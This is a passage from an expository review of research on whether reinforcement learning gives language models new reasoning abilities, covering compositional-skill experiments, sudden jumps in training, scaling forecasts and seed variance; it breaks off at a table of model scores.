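Most of these experiments used fairly short training on a single subject, such as mathematics. According to Wen and colleagues, the researchers on ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, suspected that this explained the disappointing results, since training had stopped before real exploration could begin. They found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k, so their results don't show wider coverage in every case.

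In Yue's run, pass@256 fell steadily as training continued. This is weak evidence against ProRL, because repeating 2,000 mathematics problems for longer is a poor test of whether longer training on a broad range of tasks would help.

AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, trained models on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues report that it achieved statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. This is the most direct counterexample to the claim that the base model always catches up, and it comes from coding, where guessing is least likely to help. Yue and colleagues used different models and an earlier version of the benchmark, so neither result refutes the other. Together, the results suggest that the crossover depends on the starting model and the training rather than being a general law of reinforcement learning.

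The order of the training problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. This could work if practice on easier problems leads the model to solve hard ones often enough to learn from its successes.

As of 2026, Yue's side has the broader evidence on benchmark problems. The crossover appears in mathematics, coding and visual problems, in two model families and under several algorithms, though only in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The claim that training never goes beyond the base model is much less secure. Wen and colleagues have a persuasive exception in AIME 2025, which is free of contamination, but the test has 30 problems and they used another model as the judge. AceReason-Nemotron is a better exception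 because programs can check the answers. Neither side can be sure which public benchmark problems a base model has already seen, so other researchers have turned to invented tasks whose component skills they can teach separately.

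## Can training combine old skills into new ones?

When researchers invent the rules of a task, the test problems can't have been in the training text. They also measure or teach the basic operations before testing combinations of them. The drawback is that real mathematics doesn't divide so neatly into separate skills.

### Training on single operations

For *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues used a framework called Algebrarium, which generates problems in algebraic systems with unfamiliar notation. They chose four systems:

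| System | What one operation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted History | Adds steps forward and back, written in base 7 with letters as digits | FWD (ad) + BACK (ef) = BACK (ec), which is 3 − 33 = −30 |
| Enigma | Adds three letters position by position, starting again at A after Z | A,C,Z + B,B,C = B,D,B |
| Knitting | Joins two strings of stitches and cancels any stitch next to its reverse | kp + PK = an empty string |
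| Rubik's Cube | Joins two sequences of face turns and simplifies them by fixed rules | R + R2 = R#, because a quarter turn and a half turn equal a quarter turn backwards |

They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with GRPO on 12,800 problems, each with a single operation. The 800 test problems required two to five operations in a row, which no training problem did. The researchers drew 128 answers to each test problem before and after training. (They call the starting models "base" models, although most had already been through instruction training.)

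After training, the model could reliably solve 22.6% of the problems it had failed in all 128 attempts before training. Wang and colleagues define "reliably" as a success rate of at least 12.5%, or one right answer in eight on average. Its average success rate on the problems that met this cutoff was 60%.

Their explanation is that a chain of operations fails if any one step fails. If a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, it gets them all right with probability

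0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, this becomes

0.7^5 ≈ 0.168

Each step is a little more than twice as likely to succeed, but the whole chain is about 69 times as likely to.

To check this, the researchers gave the models each step of the test problems separately, multiplied the success rates, and compared the product with the success rate on the whole problem. The two were generally correlated, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96. Before training, some Llama and Gemma models scored near zero on both measures, so their results are weak evidence for or against the formula.

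The models may have learned more than "sharper primitives" suggests. The average reward began near zero even though every training problem had only one operation, so at first the models either could hardly perform the operations or didn't give their answers in the required form. After 128 failures, the highest plausible success rate is about 2.3%. By the formula, the models would then get each step of a problem with two equally hard steps right less than about 15% of the time. Some of the 22.6% therefore probably comes from learning the operations themselves.

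Training also made some skills worse. Llama and Gemma improved a great deal on operations they had been bad at, but they lost accuracy on some they had already mastered. Qwen had far fewer such losses. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the training objective, which is the average reward over all problems. If accuracy rises by 30 points on nine-tenths of the problems and falls by 40 points on the rest, the average still rises by 23 points, which counts as an improvement under this objective.

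### How many failures show that an ability is absent?

A success rate of 0.0024 is low, but it isn't zero. Whether researchers notice it depends on how many attempts they allow:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | In 128 | In 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 (before training) | 2% | 27% | 92% |
| 0.168 (after training) | 77% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A model with this success rate would probably fail all 128 attempts in a test like the Algebrarium experiment, and Wang and colleagues would count the problem as one it couldn't solve. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each AIME problem. With that many, they would probably see a success and conclude that the model could solve the problem before training. The two groups would disagree about whether training had created an ability, although they agreed on every probability.

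Wang and colleagues argue that a model lacks an ability if it never produces a solution "despite exhaustive sampling". But 128 attempts are not exhaustive for a problem with a success rate of 0.0024. It would take thousands more answers from the starting models to tell which newly solved problems had such a rate and which had a much lower one.

More sampling wouldn't settle the definition, though. The model in this example needs about 412 attempts on average to find a right answer before training, and about 6 afterwards. That difference may not matter much to someone with a program that can check thousands of answers. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer would reasonably say that the model can't do the task before training. Giving the success rate and the number of attempts is clearer than arguing about whether the ability is present.

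### Is this the metric argument again?

Wang and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but they explain it with the same formula, p^L, that Schaeffer and colleagues used to argue that sudden jumps were a mirage.

This result adds little to the metric argument about emergence in the scaling sense, because anyone who knew how p would change could predict the jump. It does count as emergent in the training sense, since nobody trained the models on chains. But the models may just be doing the same steps more reliably, so the result isn't evidence of a new mechanism.

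More reliable steps do not appear to be the whole explanation. If they were, a model that applies each of two functions correctly 90% of the time should get their combination right about 81% of the time. An experiment with invented functions found a much lower figure.

### Nesting one function inside another

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels or rotating the letters. Each had a meaningless name such as func_16. To teach the functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers showed it the definitions and had it apply one function at a time to a short string. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model on what remained. From then on, the model had to apply the functions from memory.

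A problem's level is the number of nested functions, so func_2(func_16(x)) is Level 2. In the next stage, the researchers trained the model on problems built from some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

| Next stage of training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
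| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The prediction of 81% comes from the first-row model's accuracy of about 90% on single functions. Part of the shortfall may arise because an inner function can return a longer string than the model had practised on. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the answers to Level 3 problems by type of error, it found that the model had ignored the nesting in more than half of them and misunderstood it in over a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common error was applying a single function incorrectly.

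The model was less accurate at greater depths. It scored 64% on pairs, which corresponds to about 80% per function. At that rate, it would have scored 51% at Level 3, but it scored about half that, and only about 15% at Level 4.

The third row describes rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones. The researchers repeated this several times on the same kind of pairs, so the poor result shows that exposure to combined problems isn't enough. Reinforcement learning may work better because it also makes wrong answers less likely and draws new answers from the model as it changes.

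Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts. On Levels 1 and 2, the lead from reinforcement learning shrank with more attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. On Level 5, a model trained on a mix of single functions and pairs started 4 points ahead and led by about 25 points after 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that public benchmarks contain many problems the base model can already solve, which hides gains on the harder ones.

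But the model may already have been able to combine functions before reinforcement learning. Llama had presumably seen plenty of nested functions in ordinary code. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each used only one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs might have undone that habit. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their definitions provided, would help separate the two explanations.

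The researchers also tested whether the skill transfers to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. They taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning on the string task alone. On Countdown puzzles with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% before this training, 20% after practice with single string functions, and 35% after practice that included pairs. A model that had learned to nest functions but had no basic training in Countdown failed completely. So what the model learned from the pairs was useful beyond strings, but only where it already had the basic skills.

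### Do the separate skills have to come first?

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using invented biographies. The model memorised some facts during training and found others in the prompt, and a combined question required both. In one example, the model has to name the occupation of the business partner of Global View's new chief editor. It gets the editor's name from the prompt but has to remember who the partner is.

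They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B supervised training, either on the two kinds of question separately or on combined questions. These are its scores on combined questions:

| Training questions | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Includes a relation absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Supervised training on combined questions worked very well except when a question included a relation that was absent from the training questions. The model trained on separate questions had lower scores in the first two columns, but it was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy in all three columns. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well after the same training. Two other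 models, trained on a small share of the combined questions, started with similar scores but gained almost nothing.

After reinforcement learning, the model also made its first mistake later in the chain of relations, on average 71.8% of the way along rather than 18.5%. This mistake usually came when the model had to recall a memorised fact, whereas before it had usually come when the model had to use information from the prompt.

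When Cheng and colleagues allowed 512 attempts per question, the model that had learned the skills separately was still clearly better after reinforcement learning than before it. For the model that had started with combined questions, the advantage disappeared by 32 attempts. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created a mechanism that the first model lacked. This conclusion is too strong, because that model could already answer 24–35% of combined questions beforehand. It could evidently combine the skills sometimes, and reinforcement learning made it much better at this.

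*Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to problems that chain together three to five calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. This worked well if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two calculations, but brought no improvement otherwise, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

The paper notes that this conflicts with the string experiment. The length of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their starting model could already solve many of these with enough attempts, so training had successes to reward. Chains of three to five parts may have produced almost no successes.

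*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model whose training data is fully known, so it is easier to tell what was new. Researchers trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the starting model rarely solved, even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then stalled, which fits the string experiment. The starting model did solve the new problems occasionally, so the question of definition applies here as well.

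### Practising the parts or the whole task

If a model needs the separate skills first, training only those might be enough for it to combine them by itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. One model practised single operations and another practised sequences of them, for the same number of training steps.

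Practice on single operations improved those operations but transferred poorly to sequences. Practice on sequences improved both. The researchers compared three kinds of task:

- Repeating one operation. Practice on single insertions helped a little with long runs of insertions.
- Alternating between insertion and deletion. Practice on single operations helped little or not at all, in models from three families.
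- Splitting a calculation into branches and merging the results. The models were already almost perfect on the individual parts, but practising those parts barely helped with the whole, and accuracy soon fell to near zero as the problems grew.

The comparison somewhat favours training on sequences, because each sequence problem contains several operations, so it gives the model more practice per training step. That extra practice can't explain the result on the branching task, though, because the model had almost nothing left to learn about the task's parts.

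In Algebrarium, by contrast, practice on single operations was enough to make many chains solvable. The results may differ because the models had different amounts of room to improve on single operations. Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.3 to 0.7 makes a five-step chain 69 times as likely to succeed, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 only increases the chain's success rate from 77% to 86%. If a model is already good at the single operations, most of its remaining failures have other causes, such as losing track of an intermediate result. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only a partial explanation.

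### Longer puzzles and new structures in Countdown

In the game Countdown, the model has to find for itself what to combine and in what order, which a nested function such as func_2(func_16(x)) already specifies. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game to separate solving longer problems from solving problems of familiar length with a new structure, two abilities that a simple accuracy score mixes together.

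They represented each solution as a tree. In A/(B − C/D), for example, the division at the top of the tree has A on one side and a three-number calculation, B − C/D, on the other. They also used every structure about equally often. The usual way of generating puzzles produces far more additions, so a model can score well without learning the harder structures.

After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

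In the test of new structures, the researchers removed all training puzzles designed around A/B + C or its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use these structures, first the three-number form and later the longer ones. The base model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with a budget 512 times that of training. During reinforcement learning, the model therefore learned when to use a structure it could already write.

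Some structures remained harder than others. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced a four-number expression whose main operation was division, these were its chances of being right:

| Numbers on each side of the division | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% |
| Three, then one | 77% |
| One, then three | 61% |

Park and colleagues attribute the last result to a "lookahead bottleneck". To write A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to dividing A by something before writing the difficult part. The disadvantage was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model (83% against 80%), and for subtraction that model did slightly better with the larger part last. A model can also explore partial results in its chain of thought before writing the final expression, so the bottleneck can't be an absolute limit.

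### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

Competition mathematics requires more than this, because a solver often has to notice that two familiar ideas fit together or that the usual method won't work. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 40 problem generators to test three kinds of generalisation based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's types of creativity. For each kind, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems.

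In the exploratory tests, the model was trained on easy problems and then tested on harder ones of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Accuracy on the harder problems often improved. On logic puzzles, it rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 61 at the difficulty used in training. On geometry problems, it rose by only 8 points, compared with 31 at the training difficulty. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty was only 3% even after training on the first four.

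In the compositional tests, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that required both. For example, it was trained to find the roots of a polynomial and the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69% after training. Accuracy on most combinations rose by about 6 points or less, and on the polynomial example it didn't rise. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill with a related one greatly reduced these gains.

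Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the model for combining anything. Their objection is reasonable, since their own model also failed to combine functions after practising only single ones. But OMEGA's combinations are harder to recognise than nested functions, because the required skills and how they fit together aren't given in the question. Training on combined problems may therefore not work as well here as it did on the string task.

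The transformative tests required a different method from the one the model had practised. In one test, the model learned to count words by listing cases, then faced a problem that is much easier to solve by counting too many and subtracting the excess. Accuracy on such problems remained low after training, often at 0%. It rose by 10 points in one group, but Sun and colleagues read the answers and found that the model was still using the old method and succeeding only where that method happened to work.

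On matrix-rank problems, training made the model less flexible. It improved by 56 points on problems that suited the method it had practised, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a different one.

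## Do reasoning abilities appear suddenly, and can they be predicted?

Most of the experiments so far compared a model before and after training, which measures how much it gained but not whether the gain was gradual or sudden. In 2022, researchers looked for jumps between models of different sizes, with large gaps from one size to the next. With reinforcement learning, researchers can track progress more closely by testing a single model every few training steps to see when its score starts to change.

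### A plateau and a jump on one kind of puzzle

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), four of whom also built OMEGA, followed a model in this way as it learned to write programs. They based their main task on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to it, and another adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in its earlier training. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

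The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. With 100 test puzzles, that makes 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 similar puzzles, using three different rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test case, otherwise 0 | No progress |
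| The share of test cases passed | The score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| The share of test cases passed, then all-or-nothing | Under 1% of programs fully correct for about 450 steps, then a rapid rise to nearly 100% |

The first run failed because GRPO gets no training signal when every answer is wrong. In the third run, a short warm-up with partial credit helped the model get just enough answers right for training with the all-or-nothing reward to eventually succeed.

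Sun and colleagues call this pattern grokking, a term from earlier work on small networks that memorised their training examples and, much later, suddenly began to get new examples right. The resemblance is loose, because those networks already did well on their training examples during the plateau, whereas here the score on the training puzzles was near zero.

The researchers found similar curves with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same puzzles, and with the Qwen model on another family of Manufactoria puzzles. They also trained Qwen to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up. Its score stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%. But the method failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit rose a little and stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

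### What partial credit did before the jump

According to the metric argument, a score that gives partial credit should rise steadily while the all-or-nothing score is flat. This happened during the first 100 steps with partial credit, but the partial score then levelled off while almost no programs were fully correct. It therefore gave no sign that the model would later solve the puzzles.

This may be because a program can pass many tests for the wrong reason. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes every test where the robot should be accepted, although it never reads the tape. Partial credit helps researchers predict full success only if it measures progress on the steps needed for full success.

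The test is incomplete because Sun and colleagues describe the 450-step plateau by the share of fully correct programs. If partial credit rose gradually during it, the metric argument would still explain part of the jump. That argument doesn't explain every earlier case, because Berti and colleagues list several tasks, including modular arithmetic and phonetic transliteration, on which larger models' scores jumped even with partial credit.

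Also, a success rate below 1% may still be above zero. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 programs for each, or 768 programs. If one in a thousand was correct, the model would have produced about three correct programs every four steps. At 1%, it would have produced nearly eight per step and learned much faster. Each success makes others more likely, so all-or-nothing marking can cause a real jump in ability.

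Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, the researchers saved correct programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the rise that followed was slower. In the other, they also showed the model which test cases it had failed and let it continue writing. The jump again came earlier, but training became less stable.

Practice on other puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only some kinds worked. After training on some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practiced matching repeated patterns, and another practiced puzzles of about equal difficulty that treat the tape as a number. The first copy then mastered the target puzzles almost completely, while the second remained at a low success rate.

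### When a gap in difficulty causes a plateau

Developers usually train on a mix of easy and hard problems, so the model can learn from the easy ones while it still fails the hard ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out mathematically when such a mix leads to steady progress and when it leads to a plateau followed by a jump.

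The theorem is about a very simple transformer with one layer of attention, the component that lets a model pick out relevant parts of its input. The model starts in some state and gets a list of L instructions, each of which changes the state. It can already carry out any single instruction, but it has to learn which instruction to apply next, and it receives a reward only if the final state is right. The training mixture contains problems of several lengths, with each length R times the previous one.

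Let Δ be, roughly, the model's chance of taking the right step. (Strictly, it is that chance minus the chance of a particular unrelated wrong step.) The model solves a problem of length L with a probability of about Δ^L, and what it learns from problems of that length is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is the p^L from the metric argument, but here it affects how fast the model learns as well as how researchers score it. With Δ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.066 for a 5-step problem and 0.000003 for a 50-step problem. The second factor shrinks as the model improves, because the model has little left to correct on a problem it nearly always solves.

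If Δ were the same at every length, learning the short problems would go a long way towards solving the long ones. But a longer list contains more wrong instructions to choose from. Suppose the model gives the right instruction s times as much weight as each wrong one. The right instruction then gets a share s/(s + L − 1) of the model's attention. With s = 20, this is 83% for a list of five. To reach 83% on a longer list, the model needs a larger s, and by then it is close to perfect on the short one:

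| Length of the longer list | s needed for an 83% share | Share on the five-instruction list by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 92% |
| 15 | 70 | 95% |
| 50 | 245 | 98% |

If the next problems in the mixture have 10 steps, the model starts solving them while it is still learning from the 5-step ones. If they have 50 steps, it must first become almost perfect on the short ones, and by then it learns very little from them. Its attention keeps improving slowly while its score on the long problems stays near zero.

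The theorem bounds the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next. If R is large, the wait is proportional to d^(C−1), where d is the number of possible states and C is a constant of the model that also sets the length of the shortest problems. If R is moderate, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least d^(C²/(C+R)). With d = 100, C = 4 and R = 2, this factor would be about 200,000. That number is only an illustration of how much the gap matters, because the theorem ignores slowly growing terms and applies only as d becomes very large.

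In both cases, once the success rate at some length reaches 1%, it quickly climbs to 99%. Progress is "smooth" in this theory because there is no long wait between one length and the next, even though the success rate at each length still rises fairly suddenly.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training language models to multiply whole numbers. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order, and its accuracy at nine digits began to rise. When it trained on only three, six and nine digits, it plateaued for a long time after learning the shortest numbers, and its accuracy at nine digits was still zero after 1,000 steps. This comparison is reasonably fair because both mixtures had the same hardest problems. A second comparison, with Qwen3-4B-Base, is less fair. The mixture with wide gaps was also harder, since it went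 up to 18 digits and the other went only to 10.

These runs support the prediction of a plateau better than the prediction of a jump, since the model never learned the hardest problems in the wide-gap mixtures. A researcher can't tell from a flat score alone whether the model will learn a problem at step 1,500 or never learn it.

The theory also treats difficulty purely as length, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. This matters because, on the Manufactoria puzzles, practice on two families of similar difficulty had very different effects. A mixture therefore needs intermediate problems that are somewhat easier than the hard ones and share a method with them.

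### Early signs in failed answers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked in a model's wrong answers for signs that it was close to solving a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem at each step, and tracked which problems went from no right answers to at least one.

Their measure is based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which they convert into an effective number of choices. If three tokens are equally likely, the number is 3, and if one token is certain, it is 1. They divide the average over the first fifth of an answer by the average over the whole answer:

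early uncertainty = average choices in the first 20% of tokens / average choices in all tokens

A value above 1 means the model was more undecided at the beginning than on average. Wrong answers to problems that the model soon solved tended to have higher values. On problems that stayed unsolved, the model settled sooner on a predictable continuation. This may be because a model that is undecided about how to begin tries several approaches, one of which may work.

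It is hard to decide what counts as a jump. To compare versions of the model before and after further training, the researchers drew 64 answers per problem and called a problem solved if any of them was right. A model with a constant 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. If researchers test it twice, the problem will appear to go from unsolved to solved about a quarter of the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

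The counts suggest that this happened often. Zhu and colleagues continued training twice from the same checkpoint, with different random samples. In the first continuation, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the second, the figures were about 118 and 103. The first had more early uncertainty and a smaller net gain on the training problems, but it did better on separate test problems, and the researchers treat it as the better of the two. High early uncertainty may therefore mark problems that the model already solves occasionally, as well as those on which it is about to improve. The researchers say that their statistics are not calibrated predictors of success.

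They also used the measure to change the training. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their method penalises those with the most early uncertainty most heavily, on the reasoning that the model is easiest to redirect where it is least certain. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised pass@256 from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, gains of three and two problems out of 30.

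Giving every wrong answer the same small penalty led to scores that were 17.5 points lower on AIME 2024 and 8.3 points lower on AIME 2025. The choice of which failures to penalise therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed, including a lower score on AIME 2025. At present, early uncertainty is more useful for deciding how to train on unsolved problems than for forecasting when a model will solve them.

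### Smooth curves for large sets of problems

Prediction works much better for average accuracy on a large and varied set of problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to study how accuracy grows during reinforcement learning. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems from a collection of about 53,000. The researchers kept 1,000 of these out of training and measured the model's average accuracy on them every 100 training steps, using 16 answers per problem.

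Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the accuracy at the start, C is the amount of computation used so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's preferred recipe, B was about 2 and A was 0.61. With B = 2, a model has made 20% of its eventual gain when C is half of M, 80% when C is twice M, and 94% when C is four times M.

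In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict the next 50,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict accuracy up to 45,000. Most of their other forecasts used the first 8,000 to predict up to 16,000. They report that later measurements stayed close to the predicted curve in each case. The paper's margin of ±0.02 is how much the fitted ceiling A varied among three runs of the same recipe, not the error of the forecasts.

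Such a forecast is less impressive when it starts near the top of the curve, where doubling the computing power changes little. From four to eight times M, for example, the share of the gain rises only from 94% to 98.5%, so almost any sensible curve would predict the result well. The forecast for Scout is a harder test because it covers nearly a threefold increase in computing power.

Even so, the method is useful because a developer who chose whichever run was ahead after a few thousand GPU-hours could easily pick the wrong one. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, training on fewer problems at a time gave better scores at first but led to a lower ceiling, while allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision also raised the estimated ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61 in one early version of the recipe.

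The forecasts apply only to new problems from the same collection, and some runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their accuracy on the held-back problems was still rising. The forecasts also require stable training that is already under way. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less reliable.

So the method can estimate how far a model will improve once it has started improving, but not when it will start. For a model 300 steps into the Manufactoria plateau, there would be nothing to fit a curve to. Predicting the start requires other evidence, such as the fine-tuning experiments in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024).

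### How separate jumps add up to a smooth curve

Sudden learning on a single task and smooth curves for a large collection are compatible. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems. The model can solve 200 of them from the start and will never solve another 400. It learns each of the remaining 400 in an instant, going from always failing to always succeeding, but at a different time for each problem. If half of these jumps have happened by 4,000 GPU-hours and the others are spread out as in the formula above with B = 2, the average looks like this:

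| GPU-hours | Problems that have jumped | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 40% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 52% |
| 16,000 | 376 | 58% |
| 32,000 | 394 | 59% |

The average over many problems can improve gradually even if the model learns each one suddenly. The fraction in the formula of Khatri and colleagues is identical to the log-logistic, a standard statistical distribution of waiting times. Their curve would result if each problem had its own sudden jump and the waiting times followed that distribution, but it would also result if all the problems improved gradually together. Finding out whether learning is sudden therefore requires plotting the problems separately.

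The average score jumps only if scores on many problems jump at about the same time. This is likely when the problems all depend on one method, as the Manufactoria puzzles seem to. The bouncing-ball problems came from six families, but their scores still jumped together near step 200, perhaps because all six families needed working code for collisions. Competition problems in algebra, geometry and number theory have less in common, so a model probably learns them at more varied times.

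Sun and colleagues therefore recommend tracking results on the hardest problems separately, since averaging them with results on easier ones hides them. They add that training on a large mixture of problems can slow learning. Each hard problem comes up rarely, so the model has fewer opportunities to find a solution by chance and learn from it.

This limits what a developer can learn from an accurate forecast. In the example above, the developer could predict at 4,000 GPU-hours that accuracy would reach 52% by 8,000. That would mean 120 newly solved problems, but the developer wouldn't know which ones. If one of them tested a dangerous ability, knowing the average would be little help.

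### Chance differences between training runs

Even for one task and one model size, a jump can depend partly on luck. A number called the random seed determines the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Because training is expensive, most scaling plots show a single run, with one seed, at each size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used models small enough to train with hundreds of random seeds. In one task, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs did well on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs increased gradually.

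This can create an apparent threshold where the underlying change is gradual. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, and that a successful run scores 90% while the others score zero. Average accuracy then rises from 27% to 54%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see one of four results:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 42% |
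| 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 0% | 12% |

The most likely result is a dramatic jump, and one researcher in eight would conclude that the larger model was worse.

The choice of metric doesn't explain why the runs formed two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured the model's highest loss on any token of the correct answer. This score has no cutoff between right and wrong, yet the runs still formed two groups. So successful and failed runs really did differ, even though the chance of success changed gradually with size.

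One change did happen abruptly as models got larger. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width instead. Most runs still failed at those sizes, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size. This is a reason to doubt any size threshold based on a single series of models.

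To see whether the same thing happens in language models, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced part of the final layers with random values. They then retrained 80 copies of each on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All the copies of the larger model scored in or around the higher range. The smaller model's copies also split into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

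These experiments show that a single run can be misleading, but they don't show how much luck matters in training a reasoning model. The retrained Qwen models were mostly relearning how to answer a multiple-choice question, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

There is little evidence from reinforcement learning. The three ScaleRL runs had similar ceilings, which suggests that chance has little effect on average accuracy over 1,000 problems when training is stable. Each run might still have learned different problems, or the same ones at different times, without much effect on the average. The timing could vary much more for a single task. If Sun and colleagues had stopped training at step 400, they would have had good reason to report that the model couldn't learn the Manufactoria puzzles. They list one random seed in their training settings, so it is unclear whether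 a wait of 450 steps is typical for these puzzles.

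## Does learning to reason require a large model?

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Four years later, a model with 3 billion was solving nearly every problem on AIME. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, report that their model, built at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, averaged 94.3% on AIME 2026 over 64 attempts per problem. They compare it with other open models and with some much larger systems, using scores from other developers' reports and public leaderboards. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions:

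| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
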